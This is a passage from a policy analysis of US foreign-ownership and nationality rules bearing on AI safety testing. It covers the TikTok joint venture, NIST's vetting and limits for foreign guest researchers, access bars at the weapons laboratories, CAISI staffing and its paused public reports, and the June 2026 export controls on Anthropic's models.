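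ByteDance and affiliates of its own investors therefore hold 50 per cent between them. Many of those investors are American, so their shares do not count towards the 20 per cent condition, which covers only owners from adversary countries. But an American fund with a large holding in ByteDance has a financial reason to keep ByteDance happy. The combined Chinese stake would also reach 20 per cent if other Chinese investors owned just 0.1 per cent of the venture through one of the funds.

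According to the announcement, the joint venture will control several things that worried Congress. Oracle's American cloud will hold the user data and the algorithm. The venture will retrain and update the algorithm on American users' data, review the source code with Oracle's help, and make the final decisions on content moderation. Its seven directors are mostly American and include Shou Chew, TikTok's chief executive. An independent director chairs the security committee.

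ByteDance is the venture's largest single shareholder and still owns the intellectual property in the algorithm, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance to Have Largest Single Stake in New TikTok US Security JV*. MLex's *TikTok sets up USDS joint venture under Trump executive order* (2026) reports that American companies owned by ByteDance will manage e-commerce, advertising, marketing and the connection to TikTok's global service. Gordon cites a Bloomberg report that the venture may pay ByteDance up to half of its American profits to license the algorithm. If that is right, ByteDance's interest in the business is much greater than its 19.9 per cent stake suggests.

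Critics have focused on the licence. In a letter of 29 May 2026 to the venture's chief executive, Senator Markey's office (2026) argued that the licence preserved an operational relationship with ByteDance, "violating the spirit, if not the letter, of the law". It also called the President's delays illegal. Open Terms Archive argues in *The TikTok saga* that Oracle can audit what the algorithm does, but cannot change the algorithm on its own authority or block updates that come from ByteDance's intellectual property.

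The venture's defenders can argue that licensing an algorithm is different from cooperating in its operation. That argument would be convincing if ByteDance had handed over the code once and had no further role. It is weaker if updates keep arriving from China, and the full terms of the licence are not public. The venture has a better case on data, since Oracle's servers and outside audits directly address the interest that the Supreme Court relied on. So the deal may satisfy much of the Court's reasoning but still be doubtful under the wording of the Act.

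A court may never settle the matter. Any challenge to a finding under the Act must be filed in the federal appeals court in Washington within 90 days of the finding. If the September 2025 order was the relevant finding, that period ended on 24 December, four weeks before the venture existed.

People have also continued to fear hidden manipulation of TikTok's feed under its new owners. Within days of the launch, users accused TikTok of suppressing posts critical of President Trump, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered an investigation. The venture blamed a power cut at a data centre. Whatever the cause, outsiders found the feed as hard to check under American control as it had been under Chinese control.

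### How other ownership tests compare

Other American rules define foreign control differently. In September 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, barred customers whose ownership subjects them to control from places where it does not sell, such as China, wherever those customers operate (*Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, 2025). The rule covers any company more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies with headquarters in those places. Anthropic had found that Chinese firms were reaching its models through foreign subsidiaries, and feared that the firms would use the models for military work or distillation. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reported that ByteDance was among the firms the rule could affect.

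The Commerce Department requires a licence to export advanced AI chips to a company anywhere in the world if that company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, Macau or another country on the same restricted list. The requirement dates from 2023. *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026) explains the department's guidance of 31 May 2026, which confirmed that the requirement still applied after the department stopped enforcing a broader chip rule.

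Another part of the Commerce Department, the International Trade Administration, runs a programme to promote American AI abroad, in which groups of companies offer foreign buyers a complete package from chips to applications. Its *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) excludes members based in a "country of concern", and members that such a country, its companies or its nationals own or control through a majority of votes or equity. Because the test includes nationals, a Chinese citizen's majority stake could disqualify a Californian start-up.

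The programme is stricter about AI models. The owner of a model's intellectual property must be at least 51 per cent American-owned and controlled, and must not be "owned or controlled through a voting or ownership interest" from a country of concern. The second condition omits the word "majority", which suggests that a smaller stake could disqualify a company, but the notice gives no minimum. Foreign model-makers can sometimes get an exception for packages sold in their own country.

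The table applies each test to an invented start-up and to the TikTok joint venture. The start-up's American founders run it, a Chinese company owns 25 per cent of it, and Americans own the rest.

| Rule | Ownership that triggers it | Start-up with a 25% Chinese stake | TikTok joint venture |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok law, April 2024 | 20% or more, or direction or control | Meets the definition of foreign control | Just under 20%; the President accepted the deal, but critics dispute the remaining ties |
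| Anthropic's customer rule, September 2025 | More than 50%, or another ownership structure that gives control | Probably allowed, unless the stake gives control | Probably allowed, for the same reason |
| Chip guidance, May 2026 | Headquarters of the company or its ultimate parent | No licence needed on this ground | No obvious Chinese parent |
| AI exports programme, most members | Majority of votes or equity | Eligible | Eligible |
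| AI exports programme, model owners | Less than 51% American, or a disqualifying interest from a country of concern | Unclear | Would fail if the model were TikTok's algorithm, since ByteDance owns it |

A Californian subsidiary wholly owned by a Chinese company would fail all of these tests. The tests differ on minority stakes, partly because they serve different purposes. A low threshold makes sense for a platform used by half the country, because a minority shareholder who can influence it is a serious concern. Anthropic has to apply its rule to a very large number of customers, and majority ownership is easier to check. The exports programme puts the government's name on the product, which may be why its test gives particular weight to who owns the model.

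A low ownership threshold will catch some passive investors who have no say in how the company is run, while a high one misses companies that depend on a Chinese supplier, lender or licensor without being majority-owned by one. Lawyers can also structure ownership to fall just below any published number, as ByteDance's 19.9 per cent stake shows. A clause about actual control makes that harder, but a company cannot be sure whether it counts as foreign-controlled until somebody rules on its case.

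### From a platform to one employee

None of the four rules was written to cover an individual taking part in a meeting, but the central argument about TikTok also applies to a ByteDance employee who joins a safety-testing group. China can put pressure on ByteDance, and ByteDance can give its employee instructions. Anthropic makes a version of this argument when it says that such companies find it hard to resist legal demands, whatever their employees would prefer. On this view, an employee's honesty offers little protection, because she may pass on what she knows in an ordinary work report without knowing where it will go next.

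But an employee, unlike a database, can refuse, resign or tell someone. American law also protects a person in California if her employer asks her to break a confidentiality agreement. The 2022 tracking of journalists is a reason not to rely too heavily on these protections, since some of the employees who took part worked in the United States. That case involved only a few people at a very large company, though, and they used access that ByteDance itself had given them.

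The Supreme Court's reasons apply less well to a member of a working group. The Court relied on TikTok's scale and on an automatic, continuous flow of data about 170 million people, whereas a member sees only what colleagues choose to share. The comparison with TikTok is weak for general discussion of test methods. It is closer for an unpublished answer key or a way around a model's safeguards, where a single leak could do serious damage and the number of people involved hardly matters.

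Officials negotiated with ByteDance for two years before Congress acted, and a ban threatened to close a platform where millions of people spoke. Keeping one person out of one sensitive channel also does much less harm, so it should need less justification, though it should still need some. The Court deferred to Congress after years of investigation, and an administrator who removes somebody based on a LinkedIn profile has no comparable record.

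Congress came close to writing a test of foreign control for individuals. In the same package as the TikTok law, it barred data brokers from supplying Americans' sensitive data to foreign adversaries. In the U.S. Code, the data-broker law defines control almost as the TikTok law does, but its definition applies to "an individual or entity". An American who takes orders from a Chinese company could arguably meet that definition. But the ban covers only transfers to adversary countries and entities under their control, so the reference to individuals has little obvious effect.

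Ownership tests also give odd results when applied to staff. Two engineers in California might both have worked for TikTok in 2025, then in January 2026 one moved to the joint venture and the other to the e-commerce business that ByteDance still owns. They would know the same things and have the same former colleagues in China, but a rule based on the 20 per cent threshold would admit the first to a testing group and exclude the second. That might be reasonable if the concern is what an employer can demand from now on, but it would not address old loyalties or personal pressure.

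## Which foreign researchers may work inside US government laboratories?

Hundreds of foreign scientists work at NIST every year without being on its payroll. NIST calls them foreign national associates. Some are graduate students or postdoctoral researchers from a partner university, and others work for a company or a foreign government agency. They use NIST's equipment and join its staff on projects for weeks, months or years. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted an average of about 800 a year since 2013, alongside about 1,700 American associates. Together they outnumbered NIST's own researchers, of whom there were nearly 1,400 in 2022, according to the same GAO report, *Strengthening Disclosure Requirements and Assessing Training Could Improve Research Security* (2023).

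NIST counts permanent residents and people granted asylum as foreign national associates, though US export law exempts both groups from its rules on foreign nationals. Chinese citizens could apply, but NIST did not accept citizens of countries that the State Department lists as sponsors of terrorism (Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria in 2023) unless they were permanent residents.

### How NIST checked its guests before 2026

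From January 2020, a research security team at NIST reviewed every foreign associate before arrival and once a year afterwards. Applicants had to disclose their affiliations, education and foreign funding, including money from talent programmes, which foreign governments use to recruit scientists and sometimes to obtain unpublished work. The team also considered what the applicant would do at NIST, whether the results could have military uses within five years, and how the applicant had met their sponsor, the NIST employee responsible for them.

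The team checked applicants against US export blacklists, Google Scholar and an Australian think tank's database of Chinese institutions. It could also use CITADEL, a screening platform that American law-enforcement and intelligence agencies share. It then rated the risk as low, medium or high, and could refuse applicants, move them to other research, or add precautions such as security training for their colleagues.

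A separate background check covered immigration status and the FBI's fingerprint and terrorism records. Guests who had lived in the United States for at least three of the previous five years also went through the government's standard investigation for non-sensitive posts. American police files contain little about new arrivals, so their screening had to rely mainly on the review of affiliations.

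Between fiscal years 2020 and 2022, NIST reviewed about 1,900 foreign associates and refused only two, both of whom had worrying affiliations with foreign governments. It rated another ten, all Chinese citizens, as medium to high risk. CITADEL found nothing of concern about any of the ten, but NIST took precautions in every case.

Such a low refusal rate is hard to interpret. Almost all the applicants may have been harmless, sponsors may not have put forward doubtful candidates, or reviewers may have missed some who posed a risk. Finding out would require following up the guests NIST admitted.

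NIST was more willing to reject requests for its services. It rejected about 740 requests from countries of concern between fiscal year 2013 and April 2023, around 7 per cent of the total, and most of them were for reference materials and data. In 2022, for example, it refused to calibrate a scientific tool for a Chinese institute because the United States had a technical lead in the area and the tool had possible military uses.

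GAO's main criticism of the vetting was about Americans. US citizens working as associates had to disclose their employer, but not other positions, research funding or involvement in talent programmes, and they did not go through a research security review. Reviewing only foreigners would miss people like the former Harvard professor GAO cited, whom a court sentenced in April 2023 for lying about his ties to a Chinese talent programme.

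GAO also found that NIST had not systematically checked whether its security training worked. Of the 12 sponsors GAO interviewed, three were unsure what outside affiliations people had to disclose, and four did not know about the rules on talent programmes. The sample was small, but NIST relies on sponsors to notice and report odd behaviour by their guests. NIST agreed with GAO's recommendations. The Commerce Department's inspector general began an audit of foreigners' access to NIST's computer systems in 2015, but dropped it two years later because the policies were being rewritten.

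### The three-year limit

In January 2026 NIST's scientists began to hear that foreign guest researchers would have to leave. James Kushmerick, who runs the agency's Physical Measurement Laboratory, confirmed the new policy at a staff meeting on 4 February, according to several researchers. On 12 February Boulder Reporting Lab, a news site in Boulder, Colorado, where NIST has one of its two main campuses, published the first detailed account, based on anonymous sources.

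Under the new rules, foreign graduate students and postdoctoral researchers would get two-year laboratory access agreements, which could be extended once, for a year. NIST's acting director, Craig Burkhardt, would have to approve every agreement personally, and laboratory leaders would have to show that no qualified American was available before they took on a foreign researcher. Previously, graduate students could stay for a whole doctorate, which usually takes five to seven years in the sciences. An unnamed official estimated that NIST had about 500 international guest researchers, at least half of them likely to be students or postdocs. GAO's figure of 800 is higher, perhaps because GAO counted everyone who came during a year.

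NIST would review existing guests by country, starting with those from "high risk" countries, including China, Russia, Iran and Venezuela, by 31 March. Guests from medium-risk countries would follow by the end of September, and those from low-risk countries, including the G7 and the United States' Five Eyes intelligence partners (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand), by the end of December. Physics Today's *NIST to introduce restrictions on non-US citizens* (2026) adds that the three years would include time already spent at NIST, and that NIST scientists understood the rules to cover permanent residents too.

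In its first public statement, on 17 February, NIST said it was still developing the criteria as part of a "proposed update". The update was meant to ensure that the programme served NIST's mission, added value and minimised risk to the nation. NIST also described the programme as one for "short-term collaborations". But Boulder Reporting Lab (2026) reported that managers were already applying the changes. Some guests' agreements were under revision, and managers had told some researchers to find new laboratories.

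NIST said the criteria matched a 2021 presidential memorandum and its own research security framework, which Strouse, Wood and colleagues (2025) had revised the previous November. The framework's risk matrix assesses professional ties, and treats affiliations with universities or military bodies in seven countries, including China and Russia, as signs of high risk. But the rules that staff described sorted people by country of origin, so a Chinese citizen who had studied and worked only in America would still have been in the first group.

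Two Democrats on the House Science Committee, Zoe Lofgren and April McClain Delaney, wrote to Burkhardt on 19 February, after NIST had not answered questions their staff sent on 28 January. In the letter (House Science Committee Democrats, 2026), they told NIST to stop carrying out the changes until Congress could consider them. They requested the policy in writing and details of any appeals process, and asked whether NIST had altered contracts with outside partners, including CRADAs, the type of agreement that consortium members sign. They accepted that sensitive research needs protection, but argued that the reported changes went far beyond what GAO had recommended. NIST missed their deadline of 25 February.

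By then NIST's leaders seemed to be softening their position. One physicist there told Physics Today that senior managers had said on 24 February that the decisions were not final. On 5 March senators asked Arvind Raman, President Trump's nominee to run NIST, about the reports. He said he had seen only the press coverage and knew of no such policy. He would not promise that foreign students already at NIST could finish their doctorates.

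The next day Burkhardt sent NIST's researchers an email, which was their first written notice about the matter. He wrote that there was "no explicit ban on foreign national research associates from any country" and no "mandated time limit or cap" on their stay. He added that NIST was still reviewing its security rules, as Boulder Reporting Lab (2026) reported on 12 March.

| Subject | What managers told staff, or unnamed sources reported | What NIST wrote |
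|---|---|---|
| Length of stay | Two years, plus one at most | 17 February: the programme is for short-term work. 6 March: no mandated limit |
| Country | Reviews in three groups, starting with China, Russia and others | 6 March: no explicit ban on any country. The framework counts certain affiliations as high risk |
| Approval | The acting director must approve every agreement | No published rule |
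| Status | Already in force | 17 February: not finalised. 6 March: security rules under review |
| Individual agreements | Some guests must leave by 31 March | Earlier end dates in some agreements |

The last row matters because the agreements were also written documents, and some guests learned of the policy only from new wording in theirs. Nothing in the email contradicted this. Burkhardt could refuse to renew many agreements one by one without an "explicit ban" or a "mandated" limit, and the effect on the guests would be much the same. But without a formal limit, managers can make exceptions, which many of the scientists wanted.

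By 12 March group leaders were telling guests that the deadline no longer applied. NIST had stopped changing agreements, but it had not restored the original dates in those it had already changed. Some foreign researchers were leaving anyway. NIST has not published a final rule, so foreign students considering a doctorate there still don't know how long the laboratory will let them stay. Raman had declined to promise to keep the university programme that supplies many of NIST's students, but it has continued so far. George Washington University's *PREP Research Associate* (2026) advertised an AI post at NIST through the programme in August.

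### Does a time limit make a laboratory safer?

The case for tighter limits starts with the subjects NIST studies. The agency told GAO that countries of concern target quantum computing, 5G and AI, all of which can have military uses. A guest researcher who stays for years learns unpublished methods and may take them home. At a House hearing shortly before the changes, Representative Rich McCormick, a Georgia Republican, warned that the United States risked "educating our competitors" by training Chinese scientists who then went back. It is also reasonable to ask whether a check that stops only two people in 1,900 is thorough enough.

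The scientists objected that the limit would end projects halfway and waste years of publicly funded work. They also doubted that a laboratory could simply replace the people it lost. One senior scientist told Physics Today that managers had suggested hiring an American, having the foreigner train them, and then getting rid of the foreigner. Kushmerick had said at the hearing where McCormick spoke that quantum science had more jobs than qualified people, American or foreign.

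The scientists have the stronger argument about the time limit itself. A three-year limit would still have given a guest enough time to learn most of what is worth stealing from an experiment. NIST already reviewed foreign guests every year, so the limit would have replaced people who had passed several reviews with newcomers NIST knew less about. It would also have applied to both British and Chinese students, although the risk framework put Britain in the lowest-risk group. Checking affiliations more closely, for Americans as well as foreigners, would more directly address the weakness that GAO found.

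The case for restriction is stronger for particular projects. If NIST is ahead of China in a technique with military uses, it has a good reason to keep a guest with ties to a Chinese military university out of the laboratory doing that work. It could already do so under the old system, by refusing the person or moving them to other work. More broadly, a national strategy published in August calls for attracting foreign talent in fields important to national security while tightening limits on the transfer of know-how to China, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP, 2026).

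### The weapons laboratories

Congress has restricted by law who may enter the Energy Department's three national-security laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. From 15 April 2025, a provision in the annual defence bill passed in December 2024 barred citizens and "agents" of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the laboratories' non-public areas. *Congress Poised to Restrict NNSA Labs from Admitting Citizens of Four Countries* (Ambrose, 2024) describes the provision as it appeared in the bill's final text.

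The bar does not apply to anyone who is also a US citizen or permanent resident, or to people involved in certain work against nuclear proliferation or terrorism. The energy secretary can waive it case by case. Some sites support both weapons work and basic science, such as the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser at Livermore. The Energy Department may divide these sites into areas the bar covers and areas it does not.

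In some ways the law was milder than the rules NIST's staff described. A Chinese citizen with permanent residence could still enter Los Alamos, where the United States designs nuclear weapons, but would reportedly have faced a three-year limit at NIST, which publishes much of its work in journals. The law's bar on entering weapons laboratories did not apply to British physicists. The law's text was also public, so people could check whether it covered them, and they could ask for a waiver. But the law does not address Americans with foreign ties, the same weakness GAO found at NIST.

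Some members of Congress wanted a wider bar. Marco Rubio, then the senior Republican on the Senate Intelligence Committee, proposed a similar one for all 17 Energy Department laboratories. Most do not design weapons, and several run large research facilities for outside scientists. Congress rejected the wider bar in 2024 but changed how the department screens foreign visitors at all 17 laboratories.

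GAO's *Research Security* recommended that five federal agencies, including the Energy Department, check whether the safeguards in their research security reviews reasonably prevent discrimination. The department disagreed, saying it had designed its process to be non-discriminatory. GAO replied that a check could still be useful, which seems fair, since a process designed not to discriminate can still treat people unequally in practice.

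This affects AI testing because few people outside the weapons laboratories can properly judge a model's answers about nuclear weapons. A model asked to solve a bomb-design problem may give a confident, detailed answer that is wrong, and only someone who knows the right answer can tell. Much of that knowledge is secret, so the answer key has to be secret too. NIST lists the Energy Department among the agencies that CAISI works with to develop and run its evaluations, while CAISI itself concentrates on cyber, biological and chemical risks.

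The 2025 bar probably changes little for the classified part of testing an AI model for nuclear risks, because the testers would need security clearances anyway. It matters more for the unclassified work. A Chinese statistician or software engineer without permanent residence could once have helped with that work inside a non-public building, but would now need a waiver. The exemption for non-proliferation work might cover some AI tests, since they are meant to stop a model from helping someone build a bomb, but it is unclear whether the department would interpret it that way.

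### Who can work at CAISI?

The dispute over NIST's guest researchers did not directly concern CAISI's own staff, who are federal employees. When NIST advertised for an AI research scientist at CAISI in December 2025, it required US citizenship, which excluded even permanent residents (NIST, 2025).

Some posts have much stricter requirements. The person who leads CAISI's evaluations of chemical and biological risks must be a citizen and already hold a top-secret clearance with access to specially restricted intelligence, according to a copy of the notice on the Pharma Diversity Job Board. NIST set the same clearance requirement for a senior cyber post on USAJOBS, the federal recruitment site. According to both notices, the work requires "immediate access to classified intelligence".

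Such a clearance can help even though CAISI's remit is to lead unclassified evaluations, because a tester who knows what hostile groups are trying to do can choose more realistic tasks. But the requirement leaves a very small pool of candidates. Few university biologists of any nationality hold such a clearance, and applicants must already have it when they apply. Foreign experts can still contribute to CAISI's methods from outside, for example through the consortium, but they would not see the intelligence behind a test.

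CAISI is also small. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts its 2026 funding at about $15 million, including half of a two-year government loan, and reports that UK AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. A unit this small can't easily turn away qualified people, though paying less than the AI companies may well lose it more good candidates than the citizenship rule does.

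### The halt to public reports

In the spring and summer of 2026 the White House took closer control of CAISI. In April it removed the new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, where Burns had worked. Chris Fall replaced him. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that Fall was promoting new testing agreements with AI companies in early May. Later that month the Commerce Department removed details of CAISI's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website without explanation.

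In an executive order on advanced AI signed on 2 June, President Trump told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to set up a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyberattacks. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarised the story, linked the instruction to fears that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was to keep testing models and sharing results inside the government.

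Some objections came from the president's own party. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, supported a bigger role for the NSA but asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible. In a letter of 26 June, Budd (2026) argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI had used its public reports to warn American businesses about security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

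CAISI continued to publish some work. Its page on the NIST website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, a week after the Journal's story. It published a joint report with UK AISI on another Chinese model in July, and NIST has since posted guidance on handling incidents during AI training and testing. The halt therefore seems to have mainly affected reports about American models, which would be consistent with wanting to protect secrets or to avoid embarrassing American companies.

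ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press (AP) report from 8 November, cites two former officials who said the White House had recently asked CAISI's officials to report informally to one of its own offices. According to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* page, the center reports directly to the director of NIST. Fall had resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was also serving as CAISI's acting director. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the center.

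Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might soften or suppress findings the technology industry disliked. Others thought being closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and money. Either is possible, and the report contains no example of a finding that the White House changed. But outsiders are unlikely to notice such a change when results are secret, so the halt to public reports makes the informal reporting line more worrying.

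A rule against foreign staff would not solve either problem. CAISI was already advertising for US citizens only in December 2025, six months before the halt, and a test team of Americans with top-secret clearances can still be ordered to keep a result secret. NIST's foreign guests, meanwhile, worked on research meant for publication, and before 2026 the security team asked for each guest's project to be described as a paper abstract. The government may have good reasons to keep foreigners away from a particular test and good reasons to keep the results secret, but it has to justify each separately.

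Congress may move CAISI out of NIST. A House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write CAISI's role into law and require a study of such a move. Transformer reported in July that some lawmakers had also discussed moving CAISI to the Energy Department, which has supercomputers and national-security experts. That move would probably change the nationality rules little for CAISI's own staff. It could change them much more for foreign visitors, especially if the tests took place at one of the weapons laboratories.

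## When does giving a foreign national access to an AI model count as an export?

US export law can reach foreigners anywhere, whereas the rules on guests at NIST and the weapons laboratories apply to people who want to work inside those buildings. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to cut foreigners off from two of Anthropic's AI models, which no US government had done before. Several lawyers doubted that anything is exported when a foreigner types a question into a model and reads the reply. The issue matters to foreign evaluators because much of their testing is done this way.

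### How the deemed-export rule works

Export control is a system of licences for sending sensitive things abroad. In the United States, the State Department controls weapons, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls "dual-use" items, which are civilian products with military uses, such as advanced chips. Most exports need no licence. Whether an export needs one depends on the item, its destination, who will receive it and how they will use it. A company might be able to ship a machine tool to Canada without a licence but need one to send the same tool to China.

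BIS's rulebook, the Export Administration Regulations, covers information as well as goods. It defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use a product, such as a design drawing or a manufacturing recipe. Someone who sees this information in the United States can take it to another country in their memory, so the rules treat some disclosures inside the United States as exports. Lawyers call these deemed exports.

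Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), sending an item out of the United States "in any manner" is an export, and so is releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. A company has to answer several questions to determine whether a disclosure within the United States needs a licence.

The answer depends first on what the person would receive. The deemed-export rule covers technology and source code "but not object code". Source code is the readable form in which programmers write a program, while object code is the version a computer runs, which people can hardly read. Letting a foreign colleague in Boston run a program is therefore different from letting her read its source code.

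Next, the company has to determine whether it would "release" the material. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, written for the university's own researchers, lists demonstrations, oral briefings, site visits and any transmission of non-public data as ways this can happen. But when BIS revised the rules in 2016, it explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not a release because the technology has not been revealed.

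The recipient must also be a foreign person. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, the rule exempts US citizens, lawful permanent residents (green card holders) and protected persons such as refugees. It covers everyone else, including tourists and diplomats. A Chinese citizen on a work visa is therefore a foreign person, but one with a green card is not.

Finally, the company has to work out which country the export counts as going to. The rule uses the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security says that a release to an Indian who becomes a British citizen and keeps his Indian citizenship counts as a release to Britain. The company needs a licence only if it would need one to send the same technology to Britain.

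Under this test, someone who grew up in China and later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian, even if her parents still live in Beijing. The State Department's rules for weapons are stricter and count every country where the person has ever held citizenship or now holds permanent residency. A person's employer doesn't matter under either test, so an American citizen working for ByteDance's Californian subsidiary would not count as a foreign person. However, a company organised abroad is itself a foreign person.

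The same logic applies overseas. If an American company sends controlled technology to a firm in one country, and the firm wants to share it with an employee from another, the firm may first need a licence for the employee's country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports* page calls such sharing a deemed re-export.

### The directive of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

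Late on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, telling it to apply for a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any other country or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's report on a copy of the letter. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026).

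Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company in confidence that it now needs a licence for a given export. The requirement takes effect at once, without a public proposal or comment period. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has often sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. This letter was the first to cover nearly every foreigner in the world.

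It also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic and most news reports described the people affected as "foreign nationals", and some reports said "non-citizen employees", but Lutnick used the legal term. Under that term, an employee with a green card could have kept working with the models.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone outside the company, including American customers. Its older models kept running. Anthropic later changed its privacy policy to let it collect data on citizenship and nationality, and HSF Kramer presumes it did so to comply with the order. If so, a rule about a few dangerous uses may have led the company to start asking ordinary customers about their nationality.

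The government gave its explanation piecemeal. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing, had reported a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises his account, in which the weakness was grave and the export control was a reluctant last resort. A senior official accused the company of "recklessness", according to the Fox Business report *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026).

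Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and that other companies' publicly sold models, which the government had not restricted, could do the same things. It called the order a misunderstanding and said that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. It did not deny that the government should be able to block a dangerous model, but said that this power should rest on a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in statute (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

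Some observers had little sympathy for Anthropic, which had spent the spring telling people that an earlier Mythos model was too dangerous for general release. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, told his followers that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition will eventually find a government that believes it. Others suspected the government of holding a grudge. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models, and Anthropic was challenging that label in court.

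The public has only the two sides' descriptions of how serious the weakness was. Anthropic later tested other models and reported that several weaker ones could do what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. It also said that researchers at CAISI, the government's testing centre, had examined the safeguards from before and after the fix and agreed that both sets were extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls. If Anthropic described CAISI's view correctly, the department's technical staff were less worried than its secretary had been, or became so within two weeks.

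A rule about foreigners was an odd way to deal with the weakness, however serious it was, because an American criminal could exploit a faulty safeguard as easily as a foreign one. The order took the model away from American criminals only because Anthropic could not tell which of its customers were foreign. If the company had been able to check nationality, millions of Americans could have kept using a model the government thought unsafe. Rozenshtein also points out that barring foreign employees could remove some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguard.

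### Annex A and the end of the controls

Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again on 26 June. He had decided that enough safeguards were in place for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, the first report of the letter. The organisations listed in an attachment, Annex A, no longer needed a licence, and neither did their foreign employees or Anthropic's. Anthropic described the recipients as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, such as power and banking systems.

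Fable 5, the more heavily protected model, stayed under export control. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* adds that Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time.

On 12 June, access to Mythos 5 depended on a person's legal status. From 26 June, Annex A made it depend on the person's employer, so a foreign citizen at a listed organisation could use the model but an equally skilled colleague at an unlisted university could not. The government apparently relied on employers to vet and supervise their own staff. This is easier to administer than checking every user's nationality, but it gives independent researchers no obvious way to get access.

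The Commerce Department removed the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. By then the company had trained a new filter against the reported weakness, though the filter also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). He did not say what Anthropic would have had to do to end the controls sooner.

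Four members of Congress, two from each party, had asked him about that in a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They requested the technical evaluations behind the decision, the criteria for lifting it, and the name of whoever had the power to lift it. They also asked whether the department had tested rival models against the same standard. Frazier (2026) makes a related complaint in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute. He argues that people should be able to know a rule before they break it, and that the government should treat like cases alike. The order badly fails the first requirement. On equal treatment, the government could answer that it had a specific report about Fable 5 and none about the other models.

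### Does a prompt and a reply "release" a model?

Lutnick cited two legal provisions in his first letter. Section 744.22 of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Section 4817 of title 50 of the U.S. Code allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

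Neither provision fits the order well. The military-intelligence provision concerns a short list of countries, but the order covered Britons and Canadians too. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Lutnick did not identify any military-intelligence use that the models made possible. The interim-controls provision belongs to a statute that also sets out a consultation and public notice process, and the members of Congress wanted to know whether the department had skipped it. The models' reported ability to find and exploit security flaws did give the department some factual basis for worrying about foreign spies. The law firm Mayer Brown accepts this in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), but says a worldwide requirement on those grounds has no precedent.

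A bigger problem is that both provisions apply only to exports and transfers, so the department also had to show that using a model through an interface counts as one of these. The user sends a prompt over the internet to a model running on servers that Anthropic controls and gets back text, but never receives the weights, the design or the source code. The Harvard Law Review essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this exchange as a release of the model.

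The essay relies on three comparisons. First, the 2016 explanation of "release" excludes potential access, and a customer who could in theory learn something about the model's workings from its answers has only potential access. Second, a foreign colleague in the United States may receive object code without any deemed export, even though object code gives its user far more to study than a chat window does. Third, BIS has long treated cloud computing, in which customers run software on someone else's computers, as a service outside its rules.

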